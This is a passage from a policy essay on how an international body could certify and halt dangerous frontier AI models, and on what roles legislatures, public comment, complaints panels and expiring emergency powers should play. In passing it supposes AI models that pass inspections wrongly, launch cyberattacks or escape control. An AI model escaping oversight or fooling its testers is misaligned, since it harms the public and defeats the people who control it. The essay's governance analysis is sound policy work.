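Because developers are concentrated in the United States and China, some legislatures could do much more than others to undermine the halt if governments ignored them. Congress could withhold the necessary law and money, and the European Parliament could influence whether the company kept access to a large market. Kenya's parliament could do neither, so excluding it would hardly affect whether the halt worked. The moral case for including Kenya is stronger than the practical one, because an attack by a model that the inspectors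 had wrongly passed could black out Nairobi.

An agency would also have trouble finding independent experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They cite an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. The agency would have to draw its inspectors from this small group or depend on companies to explain their own models. Large banks gained influence over the Basel standards through a similar advantage. Even Trager and colleagues' report has two Microsoft employees among its 12 authors, which doesn't discredit it but shows how much industry and governance research overlap. If only governments and companies saw the tests, outsiders could not tell whether an easy test reflected technical judgement or a favour.

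Rivalry between the US and China could both strengthen and weaken oversight. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe aviation, but their interests in AI regulation diverge more. US and Chinese inspectors would probably check each other more rigorously than bank regulators from friendly countries do, which could replace some outside scrutiny. But they would look only for what worried their own governments. Both governments might welcome a threshold that kept every other country's developers behind their own.

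Speed is the strongest argument for leaving legislatures out of at least some decisions. The Council of Europe's convention took 29 months from the committee's first full meeting to its opening for signature. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), UK AISI estimated that the length of task completed 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months:

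29 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 6.9 doublings, and 2^6.9 ≈ 120

If that pace continued, models would go from managing one-hour tasks when talks began to managing 120-hour tasks, or three working weeks, when governments signed. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for the whole period since 2019, which would mean an 18-fold increase rather than 120-fold. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Its tasks come mostly from software work, and a model's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can manage.

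The calculation is a good argument against writing a particular threshold into a treaty, but legislatures could still approve the institution and authorise it to change thresholds within limits. The Council of Europe's convention contains general principles that don't go out of date every few months.

### The case for a small group

Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers because each additional one can slow an agreement down or stop it. If each of 60 governments independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a proposal under a consensus rule, it would pass only about 30 per cent of the time. With only two governments, each with a 20 per cent chance of blocking it, the proposal would pass 64 per cent of the time.

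A veto also lets a government with little interest in the subject trade its consent for something else. In July 2014 India held up a World Trade Organization deal on customs procedures, which it had accepted the previous December, to get better terms on public food stocks. The two sides settled the dispute that November, but four months would be a long time to wait for an updated AI threshold. India did have a serious grievance about food, though, and few other ways to make richer countries listen.

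More participants can also mean more leaks. According to Trager and colleagues, countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. An AI inspector might similarly learn how to train a better model, or a test report might reveal how to attack a hospital. Certification reduces this risk by leaving companies' secrets with their own national regulator. To limit leaks, the IAEA lets governments brief its director and a few staff members in private.

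Letting outside groups take part does not guarantee balance either. Companies would have the same advantage that banks had in the Basel consultations, since a patients' group may have only one person who follows AI in their spare time.

Some closed or private bodies work well. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private non-profit, runs the internet's address system effectively, although critics have long complained that it lacks legitimate oversight. A government worried about a model escaping next month might reasonably prefer a similar body to a fairer one still negotiating its voting rules.

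### The reply from democratic theory

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance mainly by its outcomes. They argue that a governing body also needs political legitimacy, which requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance lacks important parts of it. They mean legitimacy in the normative sense, so even an effective and popular institution could fail their test.

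The invented threshold helps explain their objection. Suppose two governments chose it wisely and no attack ever succeeded. People elsewhere would have been lucky in who decided for them, but they would still have had no say in how much risk they should run to let others use a better model.

Erman and Furendal's standard is hard to meet across borders. There is no world electorate, and giving every government a vote would include many that don't represent their people. For example, a seat for China on the board would give Chinese citizens no more say than they have now. A supporter of the MIRI treaty could reply that people have to survive before they can vote. But a body that can prevent extinction needs enormous powers, which could do great harm if nobody could correct its mistakes. The size of the danger is therefore a reason for both fast action and outside control.

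In their 2006 article, Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard for legitimacy than global democracy, which isn't yet possible. They want an international body to avoid serious injustice, achieve more than the feasible alternatives, follow its own rules, and give outsiders enough reliable information to challenge it. A closed AI agency might meet the first three conditions, but it would find the fourth very difficult to meet if it kept its tests secret.

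*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) deals with legitimacy in the sociological sense. It covers AI systems and the companies behind them rather than international bodies, but its point that good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance applies to both. People also need rules from institutions they recognise, reasons they can follow, and a way to challenge a decision.

The US directive against Anthropic's models in June came from a recognised government but gave almost no reasons. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical specialists from the United States and allied countries asked US officials to lift the directive and make future risk assessments open and scientific. They had many practical reasons to want the models back, so the letter doesn't prove that an explanation would have satisfied them. But an explanation would have let them dispute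 the government's reasoning and not just its secrecy.

### Giving legislatures a role

A vote on the founding treaty is the most obvious remedy and has the longest record. A vote can improve an agreement, as the European Parliament's did with the bank data agreement in 2010, but it can also take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1997. A fixed deadline for the vote, borrowed from the fast-track procedure for trade, would reduce the delay but not guarantee approval. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that Congress should "counter excessive foreign regulation", according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. But if Congress opposes the institution that strongly, it can withhold the institution's funding later, even without a vote on the treaty.

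Once the institution is founded, a few legislators could receive secret information. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament who can see classified material. They can tell colleagues whether the agencies are behaving properly without revealing what they saw. The weakness is that the government controls what the committee may publish. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public didn't get it until July 2020, after an election.

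To oversee an AI agency, the committee would also need access to material from other governments. Under the secrecy rule that Scher and colleagues describe, a British committee might need US permission to read a report on a US model. The founding treaty could give cleared legislators a right to such reports. Leaks would become a little more likely, and some governments would probably share less. But nine extra readers would add little risk compared with the hundreds of company employees and officials who would already have the information.

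A parliamentary assembly would bring together legislators from the member countries. The Council of Europe's assembly could only advise on the AI convention, but it elects each judge of the European Court of Human Rights from three candidates nominated by a member government. An AI agency could choose its director or a complaints panel the same way. This would cost relatively little and would not delay a halt. But legislators from authoritarian countries would vote too, and Congress might refuse to send anyone.

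### Giving everyone else a role

Public comment is inexpensive and familiar. The Basel Committee normally allows 90 days for comments, which is acceptable for a testing standard but far too long for an order to halt a dangerous model. An agency could partly offset companies' advantage in this process by publishing a reply to each main objection and paying for independent analysis for groups that can't afford it.

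Balanced seats go further by giving outsiders votes. At the International Labour Organization's yearly conference, each country has four delegates who vote separately, two from government, one from employers and one from workers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups so that the timber industry can't outvote the rest.

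Both bodies also show the drawbacks. Employers and workers at the labour organisation have argued since 2012 about whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike, and in 2023 its governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. Greenpeace International left the Forest Stewardship Council in 2018 because it no longer thought the scheme protected forests consistently. It is also less clear who should have the seats in an AI institution, because people who might suffer from an engineered virus have no organisation to represent them as unions represent workers.

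Advisory seats would avoid some deadlocks, since members could speak but not block a decision. The seats would work better than the Security and Prosperity Partnership's advisory council if companies held only some of them. The agency could give every member the same papers at the same time, with dangerous details removed, so that a union would not have to react to a decision Microsoft had already discussed for months.

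An independent complaints panel would help people harmed by a particular decision. The UN learned the value of such a body from its sanctions on suspected terrorists. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's sanctions list, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the case against him. The following year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list.

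Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone from the sanctions list takes effect after 60 days, unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides otherwise or one of its members takes the case to the Security Council. The ombudsperson works with confidential material but can't always obtain it, because governments decide what to share.

A similar panel could hear from the Californian company, its users abroad, or a power company that thought the threshold too lenient. The halt could stay in force during the review, so the company could not release a dangerous model just by appealing. It might lose a great deal of money in that time, even if it won. Without such a panel, a national court might refuse to uphold the order, as the EU's court did.

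### Powers that expire

Participation is hardest in an emergency, because a board may have to act before anyone can consult a legislature. The MIRI draft lets the technical body's director change a training threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change ends after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. An order to pause a training run has no similar time limit and lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue.

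Expiry dates protect outsiders only if someone outside the body has to agree to a renewal. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency every year without a vote in Congress, and presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was stricter and gave the House of Commons a chance to end its temporary powers every six months. MPs renewed them each time, the first time by 330 votes to 24, but ministers had to defend the powers in public.

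The board of a frontier AI body could order a halt for 30 days and extend it once by a larger majority. Any further extension in the company's home country would need a vote of that country's legislature, after members with security clearance had read the inspectors' report. Congress would therefore control any long halt of a US model, without inspectors having to wait for its vote before the halt began. But Congress could also let a justified halt lapse because the company employs many voters or because members are in recess. Other countries would have to decide whether to accept that risk, and China would have good reason to ask why only US companies could appeal to an independent legislature.
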